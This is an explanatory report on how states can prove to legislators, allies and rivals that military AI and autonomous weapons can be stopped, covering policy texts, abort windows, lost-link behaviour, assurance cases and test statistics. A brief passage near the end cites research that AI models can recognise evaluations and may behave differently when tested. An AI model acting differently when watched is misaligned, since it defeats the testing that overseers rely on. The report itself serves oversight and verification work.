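# How a State Can Show Outsiders That Its Military AI Can Be Switched Off

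## What states have promised, and who wants proof

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, recommend targets and steer drones. Some are also building autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Many governments have said that people should be able to stop military AI when it goes wrong. It is harder to prove to anyone outside a government's own armed forces that people can do so, because most of the evidence is inside weapons whose workings the owner keeps secret.

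On 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A week earlier, President Donald Trump had ordered the department to rewrite it. Gallego wrote that under the existing text the Pentagon had followed procedures to ensure that such weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, "allow for termination" and withstand an enemy's tampering. He feared that a hurried rewrite would weaken these protections. His six questions to Hegseth included how the new text would prevent friendly fire, what protected civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. None asked directly whether an operator can stop the weapon.

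Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that about a week after he wrote, he had heard nothing from Hegseth's office. A Defense Department official gave the reporters a statement saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement covers who approves a decision but not whether anyone can halt an attack already under way, and the official gave no evidence that a senator could check.

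Outsiders had some reason to want more than a statement. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This may well be consistent with the official's statement, which described present practice, but outsiders can't tell from that statement alone.

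Officials tend to conflate disengagement and deactivation. *Disengagement* means stopping a system's current action, such as an attack in progress, while the system stays on. *Deactivation* means switching off a system, or one of its functions, so that it cannot act until someone restores it. For example, a loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator can disengage it by calling off the dive and sending it back to circling, or deactivate its attack function while the drone keeps flying. A military might reliably deactivate that function on the ground but fail to call off a dive in the air, so evidence that it can do one is weak evidence that it can do the other.

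The *chain of command* is the line of military and political authorities who own a system and order its use. In the United States it runs from the president through the defense secretary to commanders and operators. Gallego votes on the Pentagon's budget but is not part of this chain.

### The 2023 declaration

Dozens of states have endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which includes a joint promise about stopping military AI. The United States developed the two-page text, presented it in The Hague in February 2023 and reissued a revised version that November. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, put the number of endorsing states at 32 on 1 November, with more joining in the following days.

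The promise is in paragraph J of the November text, under which states "should implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures" in military AI. The paragraph gives two examples. One is being able to spot side effects that nobody wanted and head them off. The other is being able to step in when a system already in use misbehaves, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it. The text does not define "disengaging" or "deactivating".

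The February wording was firmer, and the stop clause is one of several that changed. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February text clause by clause.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a system | States should build military AI to "possess" the ability to disengage or deactivate | Disengaging or deactivating is an example of an appropriate safeguard |
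| Audit | Methods, data sources and documents should be "auditable"; no auditor named | "auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
| Principles | States should "adopt, publish, and implement" their own | States should adopt and implement the declaration's |
| Human judgement | Part of the "appropriate care" that personnel owe | "Appropriate care" only |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of actions critical to decisions on their use | No clause |
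| Information for the public | A public commitment to the principles | A public commitment, plus "appropriate information" on implementation |

The February text said designers should give every military AI system the ability to be stopped, but the November text listed that ability as one of several safeguards a state might choose. Under that wording, a government could endorse the November text, field a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, and argue that a short range or a timer is a sufficient safeguard.

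There is a decent reason for the looser wording. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy who worked on the declaration, and Jenks, a senior Army lawyer who did not, point out that it covers far more than weapons, including payroll and promotion software. They read "appropriate" as calling for stricter safeguards where the consequences are more serious. For weapons, that reading should require something close to the February clause, but each state judges for itself what is appropriate.

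Their main illustration, more surprisingly, is the AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct equipment on space-launch vehicles, which they praise because it reacts much faster than a person could. This is a real safeguard, but no human gives the command. A state can therefore satisfy paragraph J with a machine that stops another machine, so an outsider who hears "we can deactivate it" should ask whether a person or a machine does so.

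The declaration has no legal force. Steene and Jenks stress that it neither changes the endorsing states' existing obligations nor adds new ones, and all its measures are worded as things states "should" do. It does not require states to prove anything, though the November 2023 revision added a promise to release "appropriate information" about implementation. Each endorsing government decides what is appropriate. The revision also made the audit clause less useful to outsiders. According to Steene and Jenks, the clause's drafters did not mean that anyone outside a state's own defence establishment should be able to audit. The revision therefore gave outsiders a slightly stronger claim to information but no claim to check it.

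### Directive 3000.09 and its rewrite

The Department of Defense has an internal rule with more force. The 2023 edition of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires, among other things, that the controls for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons include "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions".

The directive's deactivation requirement is a decade older than the declaration. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in November of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the same words about deactivation appear in that edition as amended in 2017. A neighbouring requirement did change, from "traceable" feedback on the system's status in the older edition to "transparent" feedback in the 2023 edition. This may be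 only a drafter's preference, but traceable feedback suggests something a reviewer could follow afterwards, whereas transparent feedback need only be clear to the operator at the time.

The deactivation clause covers procedures, so a weapon with a well-written shutdown checklist would seem to meet it even if shutdown takes ten minutes or enemy jamming blocks the command. The clause refers to deactivating functions and does not mention breaking off an attack in progress. The directive also sets up senior-level reviews, before development and again before fielding, that could examine these matters for a particular weapon, but outsiders rarely learn what happens in them. DefenseScoop, in *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

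The executive branch can change its own directives. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, who warns that officials can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise directives without asking Congress. That is part of why a Senate committee approved a bill in June 2026. The bill would write "methods for intervention or termination" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

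The rewrite began with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. Section 3(a) gives the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and requires a review every year after that. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

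The memorandum gives some idea of the policy the new text has to fit. Its policy section requires agencies to clear away "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability there means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Switching a weapon off is presumably a corrective action, though the memorandum doesn't use the words "disengage" or "deactivate".

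The document mentions disabling AI only as a threat. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that American forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. This limits any later scheme for proof. The owner may be willing to show an outsider that a stop function exists and works, but will refuse any method that also teaches the outsider how to trigger it.

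In late July 2026 the update was still pending, and Tan (2026) was arguing over how it should define an autonomous weapon in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no report of a finished version had appeared by early December. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the milestones for a planned headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. The milestones cover the choice of a commander, robotics career fields and new legal authorities, but not a revised directive.

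So nobody outside the government can yet say what the new version will contain on deactivation, and the 2023 clause is the latest public wording. Officials may have finished the text and withheld it, as they did with the targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

### Legislators, allies and rivals

The people who might want proof differ in what they are afraid of, and even more in what they can do about a refusal.

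Legislators fear that they will pay for weapons that kill the wrong people and learn only afterwards that the rules had not kept up. The Trump administration asked for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million the year before, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa, told a May hearing that policy "really has to scale with it" and that the country was probably lagging there.

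A legislature can insist on proof because it controls money and law. When the German parliament's budget committee approved combat drones in February 2026, it capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote for orders above the cap, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Those conditions concerned cost, but a committee could also require proof that the drones can be switched off.

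Legislatures can also send auditors. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, but the gap matters because an operator can only stop unintended behaviour that somebody notices. These powers belong to the legislature as a whole, and a single senator writing a letter has much less power, as Gallego found.

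Allies fight alongside a partner's forces and often host them. They fear that the partner's weapon will hit their soldiers or civilians, and that their own voters will blame them for having let it in. They can't subpoena a foreign ministry of defence or cut its budget, but they can refuse it a base, a flight over their territory or a joint operation. Gallego warned in his letter that a single incident could lead a host country to restrict or revoke American access, and that an adversary might deliberately provoke one to bring this about. A close ally can also receive classified material that its partner would never publish, so the two may settle the question in private and leave the public with no evidence to examine.

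A rival fears an attack that nobody ordered, or one that the other side's leaders regret and cannot call back. In a crisis, it might have only minutes to decide whether such an attack was deliberate. The weapon's owner may therefore badly want the rival to believe that the weapon can be stopped. But the rival cannot demand proof unless a treaty gives it the right, and it has good grounds to distrust most of what it sees. The drone it is shown may differ from those in the field, and a later software update can change how all of them respond to a stop command. The owner also has reason to be wary of the rival's questions, because a rival that could copy the stop command could switch off the weapon in battle.

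Diplomats usually try to ease tension between rivals with confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are steps such as notice, observation or exchange of information that states take to reduce the risk of war by misjudgement. A familiar example is advance notice of a large exercise, which makes a neighbour less likely to mistake the troop movements for the start of an invasion. Whether demonstrating an off switch could reassure a rival in the same way is disputed. The 2023 declaration doesn't test this, because a state can endorse it without giving notice of anything or admitting any observers.

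## Saying exactly what can be stopped, by whom and how fast

The claim "it can be switched off" is hard to test because almost any result fits it. Outsiders can test such a claim only if the owner has told them in advance which results would prove it wrong. Suppose a defence ministry makes the claim about a new attack drone. If a technician shuts one down on a workbench, the claim looks true. If an operator presses the stop button in flight and the drone carries on to its target, the ministry can still defend the claim by saying that the enemy was jamming the radio, that the operator pressed too late or that this drone had old software.

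To do that, the owner has to fill in seven parts. The table does so for an invented loitering munition, with invented numbers.

| Part of the claim | What an outsider needs to know | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Whether the attack stops, or the ability to attack, or the whole machine | The drone breaks off its attack run and goes back to circling |
| Person | Who may give the order | Any trained operator on shift, without asking a superior |
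| Place | Where that person has to be | At the ground station, within 30 km of the drone |
| Time | How long the stop takes, and from what moment | 5 seconds from pressing the button to the drone turning away |
| Conditions | Jamming, weather, the operator's workload | Light jamming, day or night, one drone per operator |
| Version | Which hardware and software | Software release 4.2 on the second model of the airframe |
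| Weapons already released | Whether anything can call them back | The operator can recall the drone in its attack run while it is more than 250 m from the target |

Published rules supply some of these parts. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has a clause about procedures for deactivating functions, and it also requires weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must itself end the attack or get further input from an operator. The directive also defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That gives the operator a deadline, but the directive doesn't put a number on it or name who decides what is unacceptable.

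Before a weapon enters service, the directive requires tests showing that technicians can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. Oddly, the clause on deactivation, which is a faster remedy, has no speed requirement.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), that contains a fuller version of the *function* and *person* parts. Under it, human operators would keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour. This covers both kinds of stop and rules out leaving the job to a machine, but the clause sets no time limit. The bill would also exempt some weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary would first have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives,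 and the congressional defence committees would have 30 days to object.

The *conditions* part is where an owner can most easily exaggerate how reliably a weapon can be stopped. The directive's definition of failure lists jamming, decoys, false signals and degraded communications among the causes, alongside human error and bad code. A stop that works only over a clean radio signal would therefore fail in circumstances that the Pentagon expects its weapons to meet.

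The claim includes the *version* because software gets updated. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved. The Coons–Reed bill would treat a "substantially similar" variant as already verified, and each verification would last three years. The department's policy and the bill both call for tests after changes to check that critical safety features still work, and a stop function ought to count as one. But two versions that look alike to a reviewer could respond to a stop command at different speeds, so the claim should name the exact release. A device might one day confirm its release by attestation, a cryptographic statement of the software it is running.

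Even a release number may not be enough for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security News Wire), Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad points out that certification covers specified conditions at one point in time. If the weapon then updates itself from battlefield data, which an enemy can deliberately distort, the certificate no longer fully describes it. An owner could partly solve this by keeping the stop function in separate code that the learning process cannot alter, and saying so in the claim.

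### The abort window

The *abort window* is the period during which a stop command can still prevent the effect it is meant to prevent. Take the invented drone again. It flies at 50 metres per second and has 2,000 m left to run, so it will hit its target in 40 seconds. Then something goes wrong. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice the fault and 10 seconds to decide to stop the attack. Sending the command takes 3 seconds, and the drone needs 2 more to break off. That makes 23 seconds, in which the drone covers 1,150 m. The stop therefore works only if the fault shows in the first 850 m, or the first 17 seconds. In general:

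latest point at which a fault can show = distance left − speed × (noticing + deciding + sending + taking effect)

The result is quite sensitive to the delays, as a few more invented cases show.

| Change to the example | Total delay | Distance covered meanwhile | Fault must show within the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23 s | 1,150 m | 850 m |
| An alarm cuts noticing to 2 s | 17 s | 850 m | 1,150 m |
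| Jamming stretches sending to 12 s | 32 s | 1,600 m | 400 m |
| The operator watches several drones, and noticing takes 20 s | 35 s | 1,750 m | 250 m |
| The operator must ask a superior, and deciding takes 25 s | 38 s | 1,900 m | 100 m |
| The drone flies at 100 m/s | 23 s | 2,300 m | No window |

People account for 18 of the original 23 seconds. If the ministry tested only the button, it would measure the other 5 and could truthfully report a five-second stop. A reader would work out from that figure that the operator can save the target until the drone is 250 m away, as in the last row of the first table. This is true only if the operator has already decided to stop the drone. If nobody has noticed the fault yet, the limit is 1,150 m. The *time* part of the claim therefore has to include its starting point.

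The 8 seconds for noticing also apply only if somebody is watching. Pentagon guidelines from 2021 call for "real-time monitoring" of military AI, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review of ten AI projects, told reporters for a story carried by KJZZ that the guidelines are only a memo, not a department instruction. If a project's officials don't know whether anyone will monitor it, they can't give a time for noticing or a total that includes it.

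An owner might want to shorten the decision. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025), a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, cites reporting that some operators of AI targeting tools in Gaza spent roughly 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that it was male. It adds that Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so it's unclear how typical this was. Those operators were approving attacks, not stopping them. Haste does less harm when stopping an attack, since a mistaken stop usually means a missed target and perhaps a lost drone, while a mistaken approval can kill the wrong person. A standing order to stop when in doubt could therefore shorten the 10 seconds without much loss of care, though a commander whose troops depend on the strike may disagree.

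The window may be smaller still if 23 seconds is only the typical delay. About half of all attempts would then take longer, and an operator who faces a fault at the 850 m mark would have roughly an even chance of being too late. A careful owner would quote a slower figure, such as one that 19 in 20 attempts stay under, and say how many trials it is based on.

The other detail is what the machine does after the stop command takes effect. Suppose the command cuts the drone's motor while it is flying level at a height of 150 m. Ignoring air resistance and lift, the drone falls for about 5.5 seconds and travels another 280 m or so, so the fault would have to appear in the first 570 m. A winged drone could glide further, and the warhead might explode on landing. In this example, deactivating the whole machine protects the target less well than disengaging, although "switched off" sounds like the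 stronger promise.

### When the radio link fails

A stop command works only if the system receives it. *Lost-link behaviour* is what designers have programmed a system to do when it can no longer receive commands. They can have it continue the attack, return to base, loiter or destroy itself.

An army that faces heavy jamming has reason to want a drone that continues its attack after losing its communications link, because the enemy can't protect a target by blocking the radio. But the operator can't stop the drone once the link is lost. Areej describes what seems to be such a case. According to a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian forces used ten "Terminator" drones that lost their link and then relied on onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. Her account, based on a June 2026 report, doesn't make clear whether Russian jamming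 cut the link or the Ukrainians did so themselves. Either way, a claim that an operator can stop such a drone needs the words "while the link holds".

If the drone returns instead, losing the link stops the attack, so the claim can hold even under jamming. The drone still has to find its way home, which is difficult if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, and an enemy with a good jammer could turn back every attack. The stop is also delayed, because designers don't want a drone to abandon its mission over a brief dropout and might have it wait for, say, 10 seconds of silence before it turns round. At 50 m/s it covers 500 m in that time, so losing the link in the last 500 m doesn't stop the strike.

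A drone that loiters after losing contact can still be given orders if contact returns. But an armed drone then circles over whoever is below until its battery runs low, and the owner needs a second rule for what it does then. Self-destruction is final and needs no navigation, but the drone explodes wherever it is, perhaps above a town, and a jammer could destroy a whole fleet by cutting contact.

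Designers can combine these, for instance by having a drone return if it loses contact on the way to the target area but continue if it loses contact during its attack run. An outsider should ask about the attack run separately, since assurances about the journey out don't cover it.

The Pentagon's directive implies a partial rule for weapons that lose contact. A weapon without a link cannot ask an operator for input, so it has to end the attack once it reaches its limits of time or area. The rule does not restrict what the weapon does before then. An older Pentagon rule more directly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from choosing new targets themselves after losing contact. The Pentagon dropped that sentence from the 2023 edition, although the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon there still suggests the same restriction.

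### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage but no antennas, and concluded that the drones had flown without any link to an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. If they are right, nobody could have called the drones back.

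Such a drone has no link, so its abort window closes at launch, and nobody can fill in the *person* and *place* parts of the claim or choose a lost-link behaviour. Its owner could still claim that the crew can decide not to launch, but that is equally true of an artillery shell. The owner could also fit a timer or a boundary at which the drone ends its own attack. An outsider could test that, but it would be a limit set before launch, not a way to recall the drone.

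The evidence comes from one side in the war. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the newspaper's article, though its reporters photographed two other drones that Ukrainian officials showed them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* presents the missing antennas as one of several signs of autonomy. Another was that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Radio silence is weak evidence that a drone can't be recalled, because it can listen for a stop command without sending anything. The missing antennas are better evidence. Investigators found none even on some drones that failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so the blast can't explain their absence.

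A link probably would not have saved the people this drone killed. Operators had sent it towards the station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. That fault probably showed only in the last few seconds. With delays anything like those in the invented example, an operator would have been too late, even with a perfect signal. A link would have helped with an earlier problem, such as the drone drifting off course, or if the operators had changed their minds. A state that claims it can recall a drone therefore needs to show that the drone has an antenna, but the antenna alone does little to support the claim.

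Investigators could also read the drone's stored terrain images and the code that listed its targets, because the computer was unencrypted. They learned all this without Russia's cooperation, but they needed unexploded drones to do it. Outsiders can't usually learn this much on their own, because a weapon's owner holds the evidence and has to choose how to present it.

### Setting out the case for a sceptic

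Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often present such evidence in an *assurance case*, a document that breaks a claim into smaller claims and gives the argument for each one and the evidence behind that argument. A reader who doubts the overall claim can then look for the step that fails.

Marijan's account of trust is close to this idea, though she doesn't use the term. She wants trust in military AI to rest on "assured reliance, clear claims, evidence and accountability", with reliance justified in ways others can see, through properties people can test. She also proposes a "human agency impact assessment" for any AI that influences the use of force, modelled on a questionnaire the Canadian government released in 2019 for automated decisions. The assessment could map the operator's workload, the ways the system fails and "explicit authorities to intervene or abort".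 Those entries would supply much of the *person* and *conditions* parts of a stop claim. Accountability is a useful addition to the engineers' scheme, because evidence is worth more when a named commander has to answer for it.

For the invented drone, the top claim might be that a trained operator can prevent a hit whenever a fault appears in the first 850 m. The case for this claim could look like this.

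| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | A sceptic's question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator notices within 8 s | The operator watches one drone, and the screen marks any departure from its course | Timed flights with faults at random moments | Did the operators know that a fault was coming? |
| The operator decides within 10 s | Standing orders allow a stop without a superior's approval | The orders, and timings from exercises | Do units in the field work under the same orders? |
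| The command arrives within 3 s | The drone listens on two separate radio channels | Signal records with and without jamming | How strong was the jamming? |
| The drone breaks off within 2 s | A stop command overrides the targeting software | Flight recordings and a review of the code | Is this the release that the army has deployed? |
| The drone turns back if the link fails | A built-in timer starts when the signal stops | Flights in which testers turn off the transmitter | Does the rule still apply in the attack run? |

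The argument column is easy to neglect. A flight recording shows that the drone broke off on one afternoon. The argument that a stop command overrides the targeting software gives a reason to expect the same on other days, and a code reviewer can check whether it is true.

Testing each step separately doesn't show how often the whole stop succeeds. If each of the first four claims holds in 95% of attempts, independently of the others, all four hold together in only about 81%. The real rate of successful stops may be higher, because a quick decision can make up for slow noticing, but the owner can show that only by timing the whole sequence, from the fault to the drone turning away.

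A weakness of an assurance case is that the owner writes it, and so chooses the arguments and can leave out the flights that went badly. The sceptic's column helps a little, particularly if somebody outside the programme fills it in and the owner has to reply. It helps less if the owner is willing to lie, because forged signal records would fit the table as well as real ones. Marijan similarly concedes that trust by design in general cannot solve "strategic deception".

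## Test reports: how many trials, in what conditions

Most of the evidence in an assurance case like this comes from trials. If a ministry says that its operators stopped the drone in every trial, a reader should ask how many trials there were. Suppose testers fly the invented loitering munition 20 times, a fault appears on every flight, and the operator calls off the attack each time. A drone whose stop works only 90% of the time would still succeed in all 20 trials about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

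The general rule follows from the same multiplication. If a stop works with probability R on each attempt, it works n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. An owner who wants to claim a reliability of at least R has to fly enough trials that a drone no better than R would be unlikely to get through them all. Testers commonly set "unlikely" at 5%, so they need Rⁿ to be 0.05 or less. Solving for n gives:

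n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), rounded up

For a reliability of 0.95, that is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the owner needs 59 trials.

| Reliability claimed | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

To fill in the last two columns, a statistician adds the chance of exactly one failure, or of one and of two, to Rⁿ before solving for n. For a test with no failures, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives approximately the number of trials needed, which is 60 for a 5% failure rate and 3,000 for 0.1%.

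The 5% corresponds to a 95% *confidence level*, which is how often the method would give a correct bound if testers repeated the same test many times. It is not the chance that this drone meets the claim.

Even a drone that stops 99% of the time has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. If the owner instead plans 93 trials and allows one failure, the same drone passes about three times in four. Passing either test supports the same claim of 0.95, but a sceptic may find 92 successes in 93 trials easier to believe than 59 in 59.

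The owner has to choose the test plan before the first flight. Suppose the drone stops only 95% of the time, and the ministry abandons each series of trials at the first failure and starts another. Within ten series, it has about a 39% chance of getting 59 successful stops in a row, and could publish that series as if it were the only one. Readers therefore need to know how many series the testers began.

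### Independent trials, unchanged conditions

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect or predict the next, and the chance of success stays the same. Weapons in the field don't quite meet either condition.

If one crew flies one drone 59 times on a dry afternoon, readers learn a lot about that crew and that drone but little about the rest of the army. A slow operator or a bad batch of antennas causes failures in clusters, which a test can miss entirely. Spreading the flights over a dozen operators and several production batches makes this less likely. The report should give the number of operators and batches next to the number of flights.

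Conditions also change after the tests end. Drones sit in hot containers, batteries age, and crews go weeks without practising a stop. American rules for rocket launches in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required analysts to allow for storage, transport, handling and maintenance when they predicted the reliability of the systems that end a stray rocket's flight. A ministry could allow for such effects by testing some drones that have already spent months with units.

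An enemy is harder to test against, because it changes its jamming once it learns what works. The Coons–Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would require weapons to function "against adaptive adversaries", which probably means using a team of testers who can try new tactics between flights. The formula doesn't apply to their results, since every trial differs from the last, but they may find failures that 59 identical flights would miss.

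The software may also recognize a test and behave differently. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that some leading AI models could tell tests from real use much better than chance.

### Links in a chain

When a stop needs several steps to succeed, their chances of success multiply, as with the smaller claims in the assurance case. Suppose the radio link delivers the command 98% of the time, the operator notices the fault and reacts in time 95% of the time, and the effector (here, the controls that turn the drone away) works 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole stop works in 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 92%, of attempts, and the operator accounts for most of the failures.

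Testers can measure the reliability of the whole chain without flying all of it every time. If they run 59 clean trials each of the link, the operator and the effector, the chance of all three clean records is the product of the three reliabilities, raised to the power of 59. Together, the records therefore support a lower bound of 0.95 for the whole chain, just as 59 clean end-to-end flights would. A reader who multiplied three separate bounds of 0.95 would get 0.86, which is too low. But this method works only if the failures are independent, and under jamming they usually aren't.

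Jamming makes failures coincide because it affects every step. It freezes the operator's video, so the operator notices the fault late, and it delays the command. If it also disrupts satellite navigation, the drone may turn away in the wrong direction. The next table gives invented figures for a drone that meets jamming on one mission in ten.

| Step | Average over all missions | Clear signal | Jamming |
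| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.818 |
| Operator | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Effector | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.945 |
| Whole stop | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

The average success rate for the whole stop is slightly higher than the 0.92 from simple multiplication, because several failures now happen on the same missions, so fewer missions fail. But under jamming the operator can stop the drone only about half the time. An owner who published only the average would be giving an accurate figure that hides the case that most worries an ally or a rival.

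Backups help less when they tend to fail together. If a drone listens on two radio channels that each fail 2% of the time, and the failures are independent, both should fail together about once in 2,500 attempts. But a jammer that covers both frequencies can block them at the same moment, which might raise the rate to nearly once in 50. Similarly, a commander with 20 drones in the air, each with an independent 8% chance of missing a stop command, should expect one or two to carry on. A strong jammer nearby might cause all 20 to miss the command.

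### A test matrix

An average can hide differences between conditions, so testers need separate results for each one. A *test matrix* lists the conditions and what testers do in each. A matrix for the invented drone might look like this.

| Condition | What testers do | What they record | How a trial can flatter the drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear signal | Create faults at random moments, and fly some missions with no fault | Time from the fault to the drone turning away | The operator knows when the fault will come |
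| Jamming | Jam the control link, then satellite navigation, then both | Commands that arrive late or never, and what the drone does meanwhile | The jammer covers only one of the drone's two channels |
| Spoofing | Send forged stop commands, recordings of real ones and false position signals | Forged stops that the drone obeys, and real ones that it rejects | Testers count only one of these errors |
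| Busy operator | Add radio traffic, other tasks and false alarms late in a long shift | Time to notice, faults missed, needless stops | A fresh test pilot sits at the console |
| Several drones at once | Give one operator four drones and make one misbehave | Whether the operator stops the right one | The other three drones have nothing to do |
| Late commands | Send stops just before and just after the abort window closes | Where the drone goes after a command that comes too late | Every command comes early in the attack run |

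*Spoofing* means sending false signals that a receiver takes for genuine ones. If the drone accepts commands too easily, the enemy can switch it off with a spoofed one, but if its checks are very strict, it may reject a real stop command that arrives garbled. An owner who worries mainly about the enemy will tend to tolerate the second error, so outsiders should ask for the rates of both.

Trials need to include stop commands sent both before and after the last moment at which a drone can safely abort, because a stop that comes too late can do more damage than none. A drone that is still turning away when it reaches the ground can miss its target and hit whatever is beside it. After that moment, an operator might do better to let the attack continue, and only trials can show when that moment comes.

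Supporting a reliability of 0.95 separately in each of the six rows takes at least 354 flights. The five difficult conditions can also occur together, and testing all 32 combinations to the same standard would take 1,888 flights. Testers can reduce this number by choosing six combinations that include every pair of difficult conditions at least once, though some sets of three will never occur together. If the budget covers only 59 flights, each row gets about ten, and ten trials without a failure support a reliability of only 0.74.

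The owner then has to decide which rows need more flights. The Coons–Reed bill ties the standard of testing to the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which seems a sensible guide. Late commands matter a great deal for a drone that flies near towns, while jamming probably matters more for one that hunts ships far out at sea.

### What simulation can add

Some of these trials would be reckless to run live, such as testing whether an armed drone can still turn away over a crowd. Testers can run such cases thousands of times in simulation.

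Military testers distinguish *live* trials, with real people and real equipment, from *virtual* ones, where real people operate simulated equipment, and *constructive* ones, where the people are simulated too. Virtual trials are probably the most useful for testing a stop function, because people accounted for 18 of the 23 seconds in the earlier example, and an operator at an ordinary console can face hundreds of simulated faults without anyone launching a drone. Constructive trials are better for finding the conditions in which the stop barely works, because a computer can try many combinations of speed, height, jamming and delay. Testers can then repeat those combinations in live flights.

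Simulated runs don't count towards the 2,995 trials the way flights do. If the programmers underestimated how far a jammer reaches across hills, every run repeats that mistake, so 3,000 runs are far from 3,000 independent tests. DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing for the Pentagon, wrote in its fiscal 2024 report that testers must combine digital models with live data to validate the models and keep them up to date.

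An owner can show readers how well its simulator matches live flights by recording the simulator's prediction for each flight beforehand and publishing the predictions beside the results. If the simulator predicted that the drone would need 300 m to break off and the real drone needed 340 m, readers can judge how much to trust the simulator in cases that nobody flew. They should trust it least where conditions differ most from those of the live flights.

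### What American test rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for *operational tests* of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In these tests, the intended users try a system in conditions meant to resemble real use. Several of the manual's requirements are relevant to stopping a system.

- Testers must evaluate users' ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". This covers noticing and deciding.
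- The test strategy must demonstrate that the system fits the department's five ethical principles for AI. One of these is "governable", and the manual's definition of that word includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.
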